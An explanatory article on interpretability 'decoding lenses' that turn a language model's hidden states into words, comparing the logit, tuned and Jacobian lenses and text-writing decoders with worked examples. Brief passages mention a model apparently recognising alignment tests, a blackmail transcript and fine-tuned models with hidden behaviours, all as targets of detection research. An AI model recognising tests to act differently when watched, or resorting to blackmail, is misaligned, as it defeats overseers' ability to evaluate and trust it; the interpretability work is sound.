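# How to tell whether a decoding lens can be trusted when its readouts disagree

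## What is a decoding lens, and what does it mean for readouts to disagree?

A decoding lens is a procedure that turns the internal state of a language model into words. A language model computes its next word in many steps, and between steps it holds only vectors, which are lists of numbers (often several thousand of them) that a person can't interpret by looking at them. A lens takes one such vector from the middle of the computation and returns a ranked list of words, called the readout. Researchers use readouts to follow how a prediction develops, to look for facts the model has retrieved, and to find reasoning steps that never appear in the output. Important conclusions sometimes depend on these readouts. For example, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in readouts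 from the middle of a model during alignment evaluations, and took them as signs that the model had recognised the test.

Readouts often conflict. A lens can give different words at consecutive steps, and two lenses can give different words for the same vector. Whether a conflict matters depends on what the vector is and what the lens does to it.

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied four open models with vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, which many papers call layers, keeping one vector per token position. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP,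 a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes another vector of the same length and adds it:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector at one position after block ℓ, and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is what the next block adds. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at any one point is a hidden state. The notation follows *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). It doesn't show that F_ℓ also depends, through attention, on the vectors at earlier positions. A block can therefore add new content from earlier in the text.

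*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, shows why this matters with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up facts about Jordan, including Chicago and basketball, at the token "Jordan", before any word indicates that a sport will come next. Attention retrieves "basketball" later, at "of", where the model must predict the sport. So the hidden state at "Jordan" contains information about basketball, even though "basketball" would be a poor guess for the next word.

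After the last block, the model applies two fixed operations. A normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, and the unembedding, a matrix W_U, turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### The logit lens

The simplest lens applies these last operations too early. Belrose and colleagues credit it to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who in 2020 took the hidden states of OpenAI's GPT-2 and decoded each one with the model's own unembedding:

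softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens is named after logits, the scores before the softmax. Much of its appeal is that it needs no training.

By the update rule, the final state is h_ℓ plus everything that the later blocks add. The logit lens computes exactly what the model would predict as the next token if those additions were zero. This prediction can always be computed, but it reveals what h_ℓ contains only if the middle blocks store content along the directions that the unembedding reads, which the architecture does not guarantee. According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one block to the next.

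The logit lens worked well in GPT-2, where nostalgebraist found that the distributions moved more or less steadily toward the final answer from block to block. It worked less well in other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before block 21 on the text they show, and in more than half of the blocks of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often just the input token. Such failures are the reason for fitted lenses, which apply a correction estimated from a corpus of text to h_ℓ before decoding it. The main ones are the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens). According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the logit lens and the tuned lens mostly estimate the next token, while the J-lens describes how a state influences the model's outputs.

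### What can disagree with what

**One lens at successive blocks.** The article *J-Space* (2026) follows Gemma-3-4b, a Google model with 34 blocks, through the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower blocks shown, the logit lens gives continuations like "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens after block 26, and "eight" appears at block 29. These readouts may reflect the order of the model's computation, from the animal to the body part to the number. The J-lens shows the same order on the same prompt, but at earlier blocks, with "spider" on top at blocks 22 to 24 and "legs" and "claws" at block 25. So the appearance of "spider" in the logit lens after block 26 is not evidence that the model worked it out there.

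Every block changes the hidden state by adding something to it, but the question is whether the content changed. The logit lens uses the same decoding steps at every block, so a different readout must come from a different vector, though not necessarily from different content. A fitted lens has a separate map for each block, so a different readout can come from the map, the vector, or both.

Gurnee and colleagues compare three lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", is reached through the intermediate step "Mars". The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher blocks. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper blocks, but below block 58 (in the paper's numbering) it gives meaningless fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first in every block from 38 onward. So over a range of blocks, the same hidden state is decoded as an intermediate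 step, a meaningless fragment or the final answer, depending on the lens.

This sort of disagreement cannot show that the content changed, because the lenses are applied to the same vector. The difference comes entirely from the lenses. Both readouts may still be right, since "Mars" may describe what the model is working with and "red" what it will eventually output.

**Two fits of the same kind of lens.** A fitted lens depends on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden state, at block 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, on a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. The English fit gave "London" and the Chinese fit gave "伦敦", Chinese for London. On a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese fits had different top tokens on 64 to 100% of prompts,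 depending on the block. When the researchers refitted on new texts in the same language, the top tokens differed on only 1 to 10% of prompts, so sampling variation explains very little of the disagreement between languages. The logit lens doesn't have this problem because it isn't fitted.

Fits can also differ because one used the wrong vectors or a different version of the model. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describe the mistake of recording the vector entering a block instead of the one leaving it. This produces the neighbouring block's map, which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens (1 would mean the same direction), so the difference could be mistaken for noise. Ni and Zou found that the public J-lens for Gemma-4-E4B came from the base model, while they were studying the instruction-tuned version, so they fitted a new one.

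### How large is a disagreement?

Papers report disagreement in several units, and the units can point in opposite directions. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which two readouts have the same token in first place. Token rank is the position of one chosen token in the list. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many share it. The KL divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

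KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two are equal. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat; with base 2 it is the bit, which is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a vocabulary of only three words, and three readouts A, B and C:

| Readout | red | blue | green | Top token | Entropy (nats) | KL from A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
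| A | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 | red | 1.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | blue | 1.05 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | red | 0.39 | 0.76 |

For A and B, the "green" term is zero and the other two sum to 0.02 × ln(0.41/0.39), or about 0.001. A and B are therefore almost the same distribution by KL divergence, even though their top tokens differ. A and C share a top token, but the divergence between them is some 750 times larger. A high rate of top-token disagreement may therefore mean only that the lenses rank near-tied tokens differently, and a low rate can hide large differences in confidence.

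KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. It is 0.76 from A to C and 0.54 from C to A. This is not a problem when one distribution is the model's real output, which serves as the reference. There is no natural reference when comparing two lenses, and Gurnee and colleagues use a symmetric version for those comparisons.

Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's distributions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over a body of text and compared the average with that of the model's final output. At most blocks, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differed from the much larger Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits. Because these are averages over many contexts, the 4-to-5-bit gap is a consistent bias of the lens toward certain words, regardless of the text.

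A cut-off can also exaggerate the disagreement between two lenses. Ni and Zou gave models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, and had scripted "peers" insist on a wrong answer. In the cases where the model gave in, they checked how often the middle step (here, Spain) was still among a readout's top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control entity. The J-lens scored 0.85 and the logit lens 0.06 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 and 0.00 in Qwen3.6-27B, and 0.24 and 0.05 in Gemma-4-E4B. Without the cut-off, the logit lens also ranked the middle step above the control, by about as much as the J-lens did in Qwen3.6-27B and by slightly more in Gemma. The top 100 is less than 0.1% of these vocabularies, and the cut-off treats a token at rank 101 the same as one at rank 100,000. The logit lens still picked up the middle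 step, though the J-lens has the practical advantage of moving it into the part of the list that a person would read.

### The one place with an answer key

After the last block, the model's own output gives the right readout for the next token, but the lenses can hardly fail there. The logit lens at that point is the model's output step. The J-lens uses the derivative of a target state with respect to the current one, and when the two states are the same, that derivative is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged. In the reference code, the target is the second-to-last block, as the Olmo notes point out, so the J-lens already matches the logit lens there. One block before the target, the J-lens map is the identity plus the average derivative of the single remaining update. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, and at the final state the identity map already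 does so perfectly.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lenses converge in the last few blocks, where the KL divergence between every pair dropped to zero and top-1 agreement rose to one. Ni and Zou therefore leave the last block out of their comparisons.

This convergence doesn't show that the lenses are accurate at earlier layers. It can look like calibration on a plot because the lenses all agree on the model's output, the one quantity we can check. But a check is only informative if an inaccurate lens could fail it, and a lens that returned the same word for every hidden state except the last, and the model's own output for the last, would pass this one.

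The end of the network is also unusual, so findings there may not generalise to other layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the hidden states, roughly how their coordinates vary together, often changes sharply at the final block. Gurnee and colleagues stop the J-lens one block short of the end in their main experiments because including the last block sometimes added noise to the readouts.

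There are no known correct readings for the middle of the network to check a lens against, and it is unclear whether a middle state has only one correct reading. The model's final output can't be used instead. For example, a lens that returns "basketball" at the token "Jordan" gets the next word wrong, but if the review's account of factual recall is right, it has correctly read what the state contains. The same review expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to report others that are absent. A single readout isn't enough to tell whether the lens has read the state correctly, missed a concept or reported an absent one.

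## What does each lens measure?

Whether a readout is right depends on what its lens measures, and the lenses measure different things. Those that score the whole vocabulary share one formula:

softmax(W_U norm(T_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Each lens transforms the hidden state with a matrix T_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding to get logits. The lenses differ only in T_ℓ and b_ℓ, and in where those values come from.

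| Lens | T_ℓ | b_ℓ | Origin of the map | Meaning of the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | 0 | no fitting | the next token if the later blocks added nothing |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓ | trained | training to match the final output | the probable next token at the end of the model |
| J-lens | J_ℓ | 0 | derivatives averaged over a corpus | the token this state promotes most, now or later, averaged over contexts |
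| J++-lens | weighted sum of several averaged derivatives | 0 | derivatives averaged within clusters, then weighted on labelled tasks | as for the J-lens, with the weights chosen so that readouts name known intermediate steps |

### The tuned lens forecasts the output

The logit lens sets the later blocks' contribution to zero, which Belrose and colleagues point out is an arbitrary choice. If those blocks add roughly the same large vector to every state, the logit lens leaves out a vector that the unembedding relies on. A trained constant b_ℓ can supply that vector, even if T_ℓ stays the identity. But a constant can't correct for blocks storing content along different directions, so the tuned lens also trains a matrix A_ℓ for each block.

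The language model itself stays frozen during training. Each step decodes hidden states through the current A_ℓ and b_ℓ, compares the result with the model's final distribution at the same position, and adjusts the map to reduce

E[ KL( final output ‖ lens output ) ]

The loss takes the model's final output as its first argument, so it is largest when the lens gives little probability to a token that the model gives a lot. Every map begins as the identity, so training starts from the logit lens. Training then runs for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million in total. Where possible, these tokens come from the validation split of the model's pretraining data.

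The target in this loss is the model's own output, not the correct next word. Belrose and colleagues chose it so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. But the loss doesn't penalise a lens for producing an answer before the model does. Suppose a state in the middle of the network encodes "Mars" and the fact that a colour should come next. If an affine map can turn those two into "red", the loss falls, whether or not the model has computed "red" by that block. Gurnee and colleagues think this happens in their examples: the tuned lens identifies early what kind of token the answer will be, and from then on outputs the most likely token of that kind. Some of its readouts hardly depend on the hidden state. In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all of the difference between its readouts and the logit lens's came from b_ℓ, which is the same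 for every input.

### The J-lens averages an effect

The J-lens starts from a small change to h_ℓ at position t. The change passes through the remaining blocks and, via attention, shifts the final state at position t and at every later position t'. For small changes the shift is proportional to the change, and the factor is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a direction generally does with the use that this prompt makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general part, so they average:

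J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t ], over prompts, source positions t and target positions t' ≥ t

Computing a separate Jacobian for every pair of positions would be very expensive. Their published pseudocode avoids it like this:

1. Run the model on one prompt and store the hidden state after every block at every position.
2. Choose one coordinate i of the target state, and add up its values over all token positions.
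3. Backpropagate from this sum to every earlier block. The gradient at source position t is the total effect of h_ℓ,t on coordinate i at all positions from t onward. Positions before t contribute nothing, because attention only looks backward.
4. Average these gradients over the source positions. The result is row i of the prompt's matrix, and the same backward pass gives that row for every block.
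5. Repeat for the other coordinates, stack the rows, and average the matrices over all prompts.

A model with 4,096 coordinates therefore needs 4,096 rows per prompt. The setup in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's J-Lens* computes eight rows per backward pass. Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 1/500 of the text used to train a tuned lens.

The formula and the pseudocode don't quite match. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the reference code sums over later positions, where the formula averages. A prompt of T tokens has T(T+1)/2 pairs of source and target, and the pseudocode divides the total by T, so its matrix is (T+1)/2 times the average over pairs, or 64.5 times for 128 tokens. This is usually harmless because the normalisation removes the factor, and there is no b_ℓ whose relative size it would change.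 However, averaging the later positions separately for each source position gives more weight to pairs near the end of the prompt, which can change the direction of the result as well as its length. The reference code also skips the first 16 positions, which attract attention regardless of their content and have unusual statistics.

Gurnee and colleagues tried several other ways to compute the lens. One holds the attention pattern fixed, so that a change to the state can alter what information attention moves but not which positions it draws from. Others keep only the effect on the current position, keep only the effect on later ones, or replace means with medians. The results were fairly consistent, though fixing the attention pattern could make the lens directions more causally effective, and the default was slightly better at finding intermediate steps.

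The J-lens ranks tokens by how strongly the hidden state pushes toward them, under the average derivative. Near a reference state h₀, the Jacobian J gives the approximation f(h₀ + δ) ≈ f(h₀) + Jδ for a small change δ. The J-lens instead multiplies J by the whole hidden state, which isn't small, and drops the constant terms. The product J_ℓ h_ℓ is therefore not an estimate of the final state, so poor next-token prediction shouldn't count against the J-lens.

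### Two correct readouts of one state

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how "Mars" and "red" can both be right. Its hidden state has two coordinates. The first, u, is 1 when the text is about Mars, and the second, q, is 1 when the text asks for a colour. Each is otherwise 0. The later blocks turn these into two scores, u(1 − q) for "Mars" and 2uq for "red", so when a text is about Mars, "Mars" scores higher unless the text asks for a colour. In the corpus, 4% of texts have both properties, 1% have only u, 1% have only q, and 94% have neither.

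The derivatives of the "Mars" score are 1 − q with respect to u and −u with respect to q. For "red" they are 2q and 2u. Since u and q each average 0.05, the averaged Jacobian has the rows (0.95, −0.05) and (0.10, 0.10). Ordinary least squares can stand in for the tuned lens, as it also fits an affine map to the final result. It approximates the product uq by 0.447u + 0.447q − 0.005. For a text about Mars that asks for a colour, u = q = 1, and the scores are:

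| Method | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged Jacobian | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Fitted affine map | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| Actual final scores | 0 | 2 |

Each of these numbers is calculated correctly. The averaged Jacobian reflects the 95% of texts that don't require a colour, where a larger u raises the score of "Mars". The affine map relies on the fact that u and q mostly occur together, and that the answer is "red" when they do. The logit lens gives a tie because it treats q as the score of "red", when at this stage q only indicates that a colour is due.

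The example also shows a limit of the J-lens. In this text, increasing u by one unit raises the score of "red" by 2 and doesn't raise the score of "Mars". The readout "Mars" correctly describes what the state promotes across the corpus, but not its effect in this text.

### Which effects survive the averaging?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that averaged derivatives and fitted predictions are closer than they look. They consider the function f that takes a hidden state to the average of the final states at its own and later positions. Its best linear predictor, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

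W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma makes W* exactly equal to the average Jacobian of f. The proof uses integration by parts, which moves the derivative from f to the probability density of h:

E[J_f(h)] = −E[ f(h) s(h)ᵀ ]

where s(h) is the gradient of the log density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, s(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives W*. On this view the J-lens is a forecast after all, though of an average over future states and not of the next token.

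So whether the least-squares fit agrees with the averaged Jacobian depends on how close the hidden states are to Gaussian. In the two-coordinate example, if u and q had been Gaussian with the same means and covariances, the two maps would have had exactly the same slopes. With values of 0 and 1, they rank the words in opposite orders.

Yan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the non-Gaussian gap, and treat the curvature that no linear map can capture as a second error. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink toward the output. They suggest this explains why the J-lens reads out poorly in early blocks. However, their formula for the total error adds a squared difference between slope matrices to a squared prediction error, which is correct only if the coordinates of the hidden state are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Otherwise, the formula needs to weight the first term by the covariance.

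Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian assumption outright. Transformer hidden states have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Some practical evidence points the same way. Gurnee and colleagues used Stein's lemma in the opposite direction to build a "template lens" for words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words w, they had Claude write passages that lead up to w, averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages to get μ_w, and computed

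t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. If the lemma applied, these directions would approximate those of the J-lens. The two lenses do behave similarly in many tests, but the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early blocks, as the tuned lens does. This suggests that the equality fails in the way that matters most for reading intermediate steps, although the comparison is imperfect because the template lens targets the next word and the J-lens also covers later positions.

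The other half of Yan and colleagues' paper doesn't need the Gaussian assumption. They measure how much each pair of positions contributes, using the squared size of its Jacobian, which they call Jacobian energy:

E_ℓ(t, t') = ‖∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t‖²

A small share of the pairs holds most of the energy, which becomes more concentrated with depth. Many of the strong pairs have t' equal or close to t, so they concern the current prediction or the next few. These are the "short horizons" of the title. Other strong pairs involve a hub, a position that affects many later ones or is affected by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues call hubs "sparse concepts" when they are stable across prompts and fall on interpretable tokens. Nearby positions and a few hubs contribute most of the J-lens result, even though the formula weights every later position equally.

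This suggested filtering positions by energy. A lens built only from the 10 to 20% of positions with the most energy found intermediate concepts significantly better. Removing or isolating the same-position pairs (t' = t) did not separate short-term prediction from concept reading; the two abilities rose and fell together. So it isn't safe to assume that the same-position part of the average gives the next token and the rest gives the concepts.

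Ostrow and colleagues look at directions in the hidden state instead of positions. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one distance τ between source and target. For a direction v they define three quantities:

- magnitude, a(v) = E‖Kv‖, the average size of the effect;
- lag coherence, ρ_τ(v) = E_context‖E_τ Kv‖ / E‖Kv‖, the share that remains after averaging over distances;
- context coherence, ρ_c(v) = ‖E Kv‖ / E_context‖E_τ Kv‖, the share of that which remains after averaging over contexts.

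When these quantities are multiplied together, the denominators cancel and leave ‖J_ℓ v‖, the strength with which the lens passes v on. This identity holds for any model. A direction that pushes some token up by 5 in half of all contexts and down by 5 in the other half has a magnitude of 5 and a context coherence of zero, so the lens misses it, however important it is in each context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a rule like "today is opposite day", which changes how the model must process whatever follows. Effects that flip from one token to the next cancel in the same way. Ostrow and colleagues expect the overall topic of a document to pass through the lens easily, and word type, which changes rapidly, to pass poorly.

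This is compatible with the short horizons, although the two seem to conflict. Ostrow and colleagues describe the J-lens as a filter that favours slow effects, those that stay roughly constant over many positions, while Yan and colleagues find much of the energy close to the source. The definition of lag coherence allows both, because a direction that has an effect at only one distance has nothing to cancel, so its lag coherence is exactly 1. A high value rules out cancellation, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts. The two groups also study different objects. Ostrow and colleagues' formula starts at a distance of one token, so it leaves out the same-position effects that Gurnee and colleagues include and that Yan and colleagues find to be especially strong in late blocks.

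To show up as a word, a direction must survive the average, and its effect at the output must also line up with some token's row of the unembedding. It doesn't matter how much of the variation in the hidden states the direction accounts for. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of that variation.

One test of the theory uses an artificial prediction task with hidden variables that move around rings of discrete states. One setting controls how long a variable persists (magnitude), another controls how fast it rotates (lag coherence), and a third adds a key that changes how the model must interpret its inputs (context coherence). In both an exact Bayesian predictor and a small trained transformer, the J-lens responded to these settings as predicted. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many important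 directions cancel in a real language model. Results from four open language models establish a more basic point, that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, differ from those of the individual Jacobians used to compute the average.

The theory also leads to new lenses, such as the ω-J-lens, which multiplies the Jacobian at distance τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω = 0 gives the ordinary average. Other values of ω pick out effects that oscillate across tokens at a chosen rate. The standard lens suppresses these effects.

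### The J++-lens changes the weights

If the effects of a direction cancel across contexts, one remedy is to average over similar contexts only. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey does this, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. At each block, k-means clustering sorts the hidden states into eight groups. Each group gets its own averaged Jacobian J_ℓ,i, and a weighted sum combines them:

J_ℓ⁺⁺ = Σ w_ℓ,i J_ℓ,i

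The J++-lens fits each group's weight on questions with a known unspoken step. Weighting each group by its share of positions would instead give an ordinary average over all positions. One of the fitting questions asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, where the unspoken step is "heart". The fitting uses only questions that the model answers correctly, and looks for weights that make the step appear in the readouts. Groups with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights, and a negative weight subtracts the tokens that the group promotes. After fitting, the groups are no longer needed, and the lens is again one matrix per block.

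The other change is to the backward pass, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it. The Alignment Forum post *R-Lens* sets out rules of this kind for the J-lens, and they are easiest to understand from what ordinary derivatives do:

- Normalisation: scaling a vector up doesn't change its normalised version, so the derivative along the vector itself is zero. The rule treats the scaling factor as a constant, which lets the vector through.
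- Activation function: SiLU multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z). The rule keeps sigmoid(z) as a fixed multiplier and ignores its own dependence on z.
- Gates: a gated MLP multiplies two branches, a and b. Ordinary derivatives, multiplied back onto the branches, credit each with the full product ab, which counts it twice. The rule gives each branch half.

With these rules, the matrix describes how much each part of a state contributes to the output. It no longer contains the model's true derivatives, so a part's contribution can differ from the effect of changing that part slightly.

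The labelled questions also make success on similar questions weaker evidence for the J++-lens than for the J-lens, because the J++-lens's weights were chosen to name unspoken steps. It has only eight weights per block, though, so it can't memorise many answers. In a more independent check, Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the weight changes that fine-tuning had made to models with hidden behaviours, and looked for words naming the behaviour. The J++-lens ranked such a word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings. When they decoded differences between hidden states instead, the results were mixed.

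### Decoders that write text

All of these lenses can return only vocabulary entries. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a transcript about blackmail, it returned "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Other methods use a language model to describe the vector.

Patchscopes copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The first run uses a source prompt, and the researcher copies the state at a chosen position and block. The second run uses a target prompt, and the copied state replaces the existing state at a chosen position and block. The model then continues as usual. A target prompt made of repeated words ("cat → cat, hello → hello, x →"), with the state inserted at x, tends to make the model output a word for what the state represents. A target prompt that pairs names with short descriptions tends to produce a description. The readout is what a model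 generates when given this vector in this setting, so two target prompts can give different and equally valid answers.

The vocabulary lenses are special cases of this procedure. If the copied state goes in after the last block, only the normalisation and unembedding remain, and the result is the logit lens. Applying A_ℓ and b_ℓ to the state first gives the tuned lens, and applying J_ℓ instead gives the J-lens. If the state goes in earlier, the remaining blocks can turn it into a readable phrase, but they may also add facts that it didn't contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers LatentQA, which fine-tunes the language model to put activations into words.

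A natural language autoencoder uses two trained models. A verbaliser turns the hidden state into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original, so the text should contain whatever is needed to recover the state. This goal is broader than the J-lens's, since a state also contains information the model isn't disposed to output. But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, because the two models train together, the reconstructor can learn to use claims with no basis in the state. Model size may also matter. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) found an autoencoder for a 1.5-billion-parameter model surprisingly workable on simple concepts, but they couldn't reproduce more complex findings such as rhyme planning.

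Gurnee and colleagues' "oracle lens" tries to reduce this risk. They first train a reconstructor to turn phrases into template-lens vectors, then freeze it and train the oracle. The oracle proposes phrases whose vectors, added together with non-negative weights, approximate the hidden state. Because the reconstructor is frozen, the two models can't develop a private code. However, the reconstruction is less complete, capturing 31% of the variance on average (after rescaling the directions to equal variance).

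On the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens gives "blackmail him by revealing", where the J-lens gave only "black". At most positions, the oracle's readouts look like the text to come. After "for k" in a piece of code, for example, it gives the rest of the line. At line breaks, full stops and similar tokens, the readouts often describe the situation instead. Just before the return statement of a faulty function, the oracle gives "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error that the code would cause. The model itself goes on to write "return d". Nothing in the oracle's training distinguishes these positions, so Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the hidden states differ. Two neighbouring readouts from the same decoder may therefore disagree because one predicts the text and the other describes the situation.

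## How can a readout change when the content of the hidden state has not?

Nothing in a transformer fixes what each coordinate of a hidden state stands for. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that each block may store a concept along any direction that later blocks can use. Only the last blocks have to match the unembedding. A model can therefore move the same content from one direction to another partway through. This is a coordinate change, and a lens that keeps reading the old direction will return a different word. A content change, in which a block adds, removes or replaces information, can produce the same new word.

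### A worked example

In a toy example, the hidden state has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The first coordinate is the score of token A and the second is the score of token B, so W_U is the identity matrix. After block ℓ the state is (3, 1), and the logit lens outputs A.

The next block turns the state by 90 degrees, which takes any (x, y) to (−y, x). It does this by adding (−4, 2) to the residual stream, so the state becomes (−1, 3) and the logit lens now reads B. If later blocks turn the state back before the output, the model outputs A, as it would have done without either turn, so the flip to B is an artefact. A lens that first applies the inverse turn, from (x, y) to (y, −x), recovers (3, 1) and still reads A.

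Now suppose the block does replace the content. The state goes from (3, 1) to (1, 3) with no turn, and no later block reverses the change. The model outputs B, so the logit lens is right. The inverse-turn lens returns (3, −1) and wrongly reads A.

| What the block does | New state | Logit lens | Inverse-turn lens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the state; later blocks turn it back | (−1, 3) | B | A | A |
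| Replaces the content, with no turn | (1, 3) | B | A | B |

The two lenses disagree in the same way in both rows, but a different lens is right each time. The rows differ in what the later blocks do with the state, and neither lens measures that on the given prompt.

The cases in both rows can occur at the same block of one model. A fitted lens has a single map per block, estimated from a corpus. If the block rotates the hidden state on most texts, the map will include the inverse rotation, and the lens will apply it even to an unusual text where the block did something else.

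### Splitting the change in scores

Without normalisation and bias, a lens gives the scores W_U T_ℓ h_ℓ at block ℓ. Subtract these from the scores at the next block, then add and subtract W_U T_{ℓ+1} h_ℓ. The change in scores is

W_U T_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ) + W_U(T_{ℓ+1} − T_ℓ)h_ℓ

The first term is the update to the state, read through the new map. The second is the effect of switching maps while the old state stays put. (A tuned lens has a third term, W_U(b_{ℓ+1} − b_ℓ), which is the same for every input.)

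In the turn example, T_ℓ is the identity and T_{ℓ+1} is the inverse turn. The first term is the inverse turn applied to the update (−4, 2), which gives (2, 4). For the second term, the inverse turn takes the old state (3, 1) to (1, −3), and subtracting (3, 1) gives (−2, −4). The two terms cancel, so the readout stays at A.

The two terms do not separate the change in content from the change in coordinates. The first term is (2, 4) when the content stays the same, but it shrinks to (2, 2) when B really replaces A and the update is (−2, 2). The second term is (−2, −4) in both cases. With the logit lens, the second term is always zero because the map never changes, so the split attributes every flip to the state, including the flip that is an artefact.

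The split isn't unique either. Adding and subtracting W_U T_ℓ h_{ℓ+1} instead gives

W_U T_ℓ(h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ) + W_U(T_{ℓ+1} − T_ℓ)h_{ℓ+1}

For the turn, the terms are (−4, 2) and (4, −2). They still cancel, but the first term now lowers the score of A instead of raising it. The formula can only show how much the switch from one fitted map to the next contributes to a readout. Whether T_{ℓ+1} is the right map depends on the later blocks, and finding out requires intervening on the model.

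### How much do the coordinates drift?

The early evidence comes from Belrose and colleagues, who studied models released up to 2023. They computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each block of Pythia 12B and compared every pair of blocks with a cosine for matrices:

⟨C₁, C₂⟩ / (‖C₁‖ ‖C₂‖)

The similarity measure multiplies the matching entries of two hidden states, adds up the products, and divides out the effect of overall size. Two coordinates that first appear at block 4 had so much variance that they dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the number of blocks between the states grew.

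This fits a gradual coordinate change, but covariance can't distinguish the cases in the table above. Suppose the two coordinates in the example are uncorrelated across texts, with variances 9 and 1. The 90-degree turn swaps the variances, and the similarity drops to (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/(81 + 1), or 0.22. A block that swapped the scores of A and B in every text would also give 0.22, although that is a real change in content. If the variances were equal, the turn would leave the covariance unchanged, and the similarity would be 1.

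Two other experiments from the same paper suggest that the drift builds up over many blocks. In the first, Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned-lens map for one block at another. Predictions got only slightly worse between neighbouring blocks, and they worsened more where the covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). In the second, they deleted the blocks of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, and only deleting the first raised the model's loss by much. Deleting a block that turned the whole state by 90 degrees would raise the loss a lot, so the worked example exaggerates what a single block does. A sudden flip between two neighbours in the middle of the network is therefore more likely to have another cause, or to come from a small drift that changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

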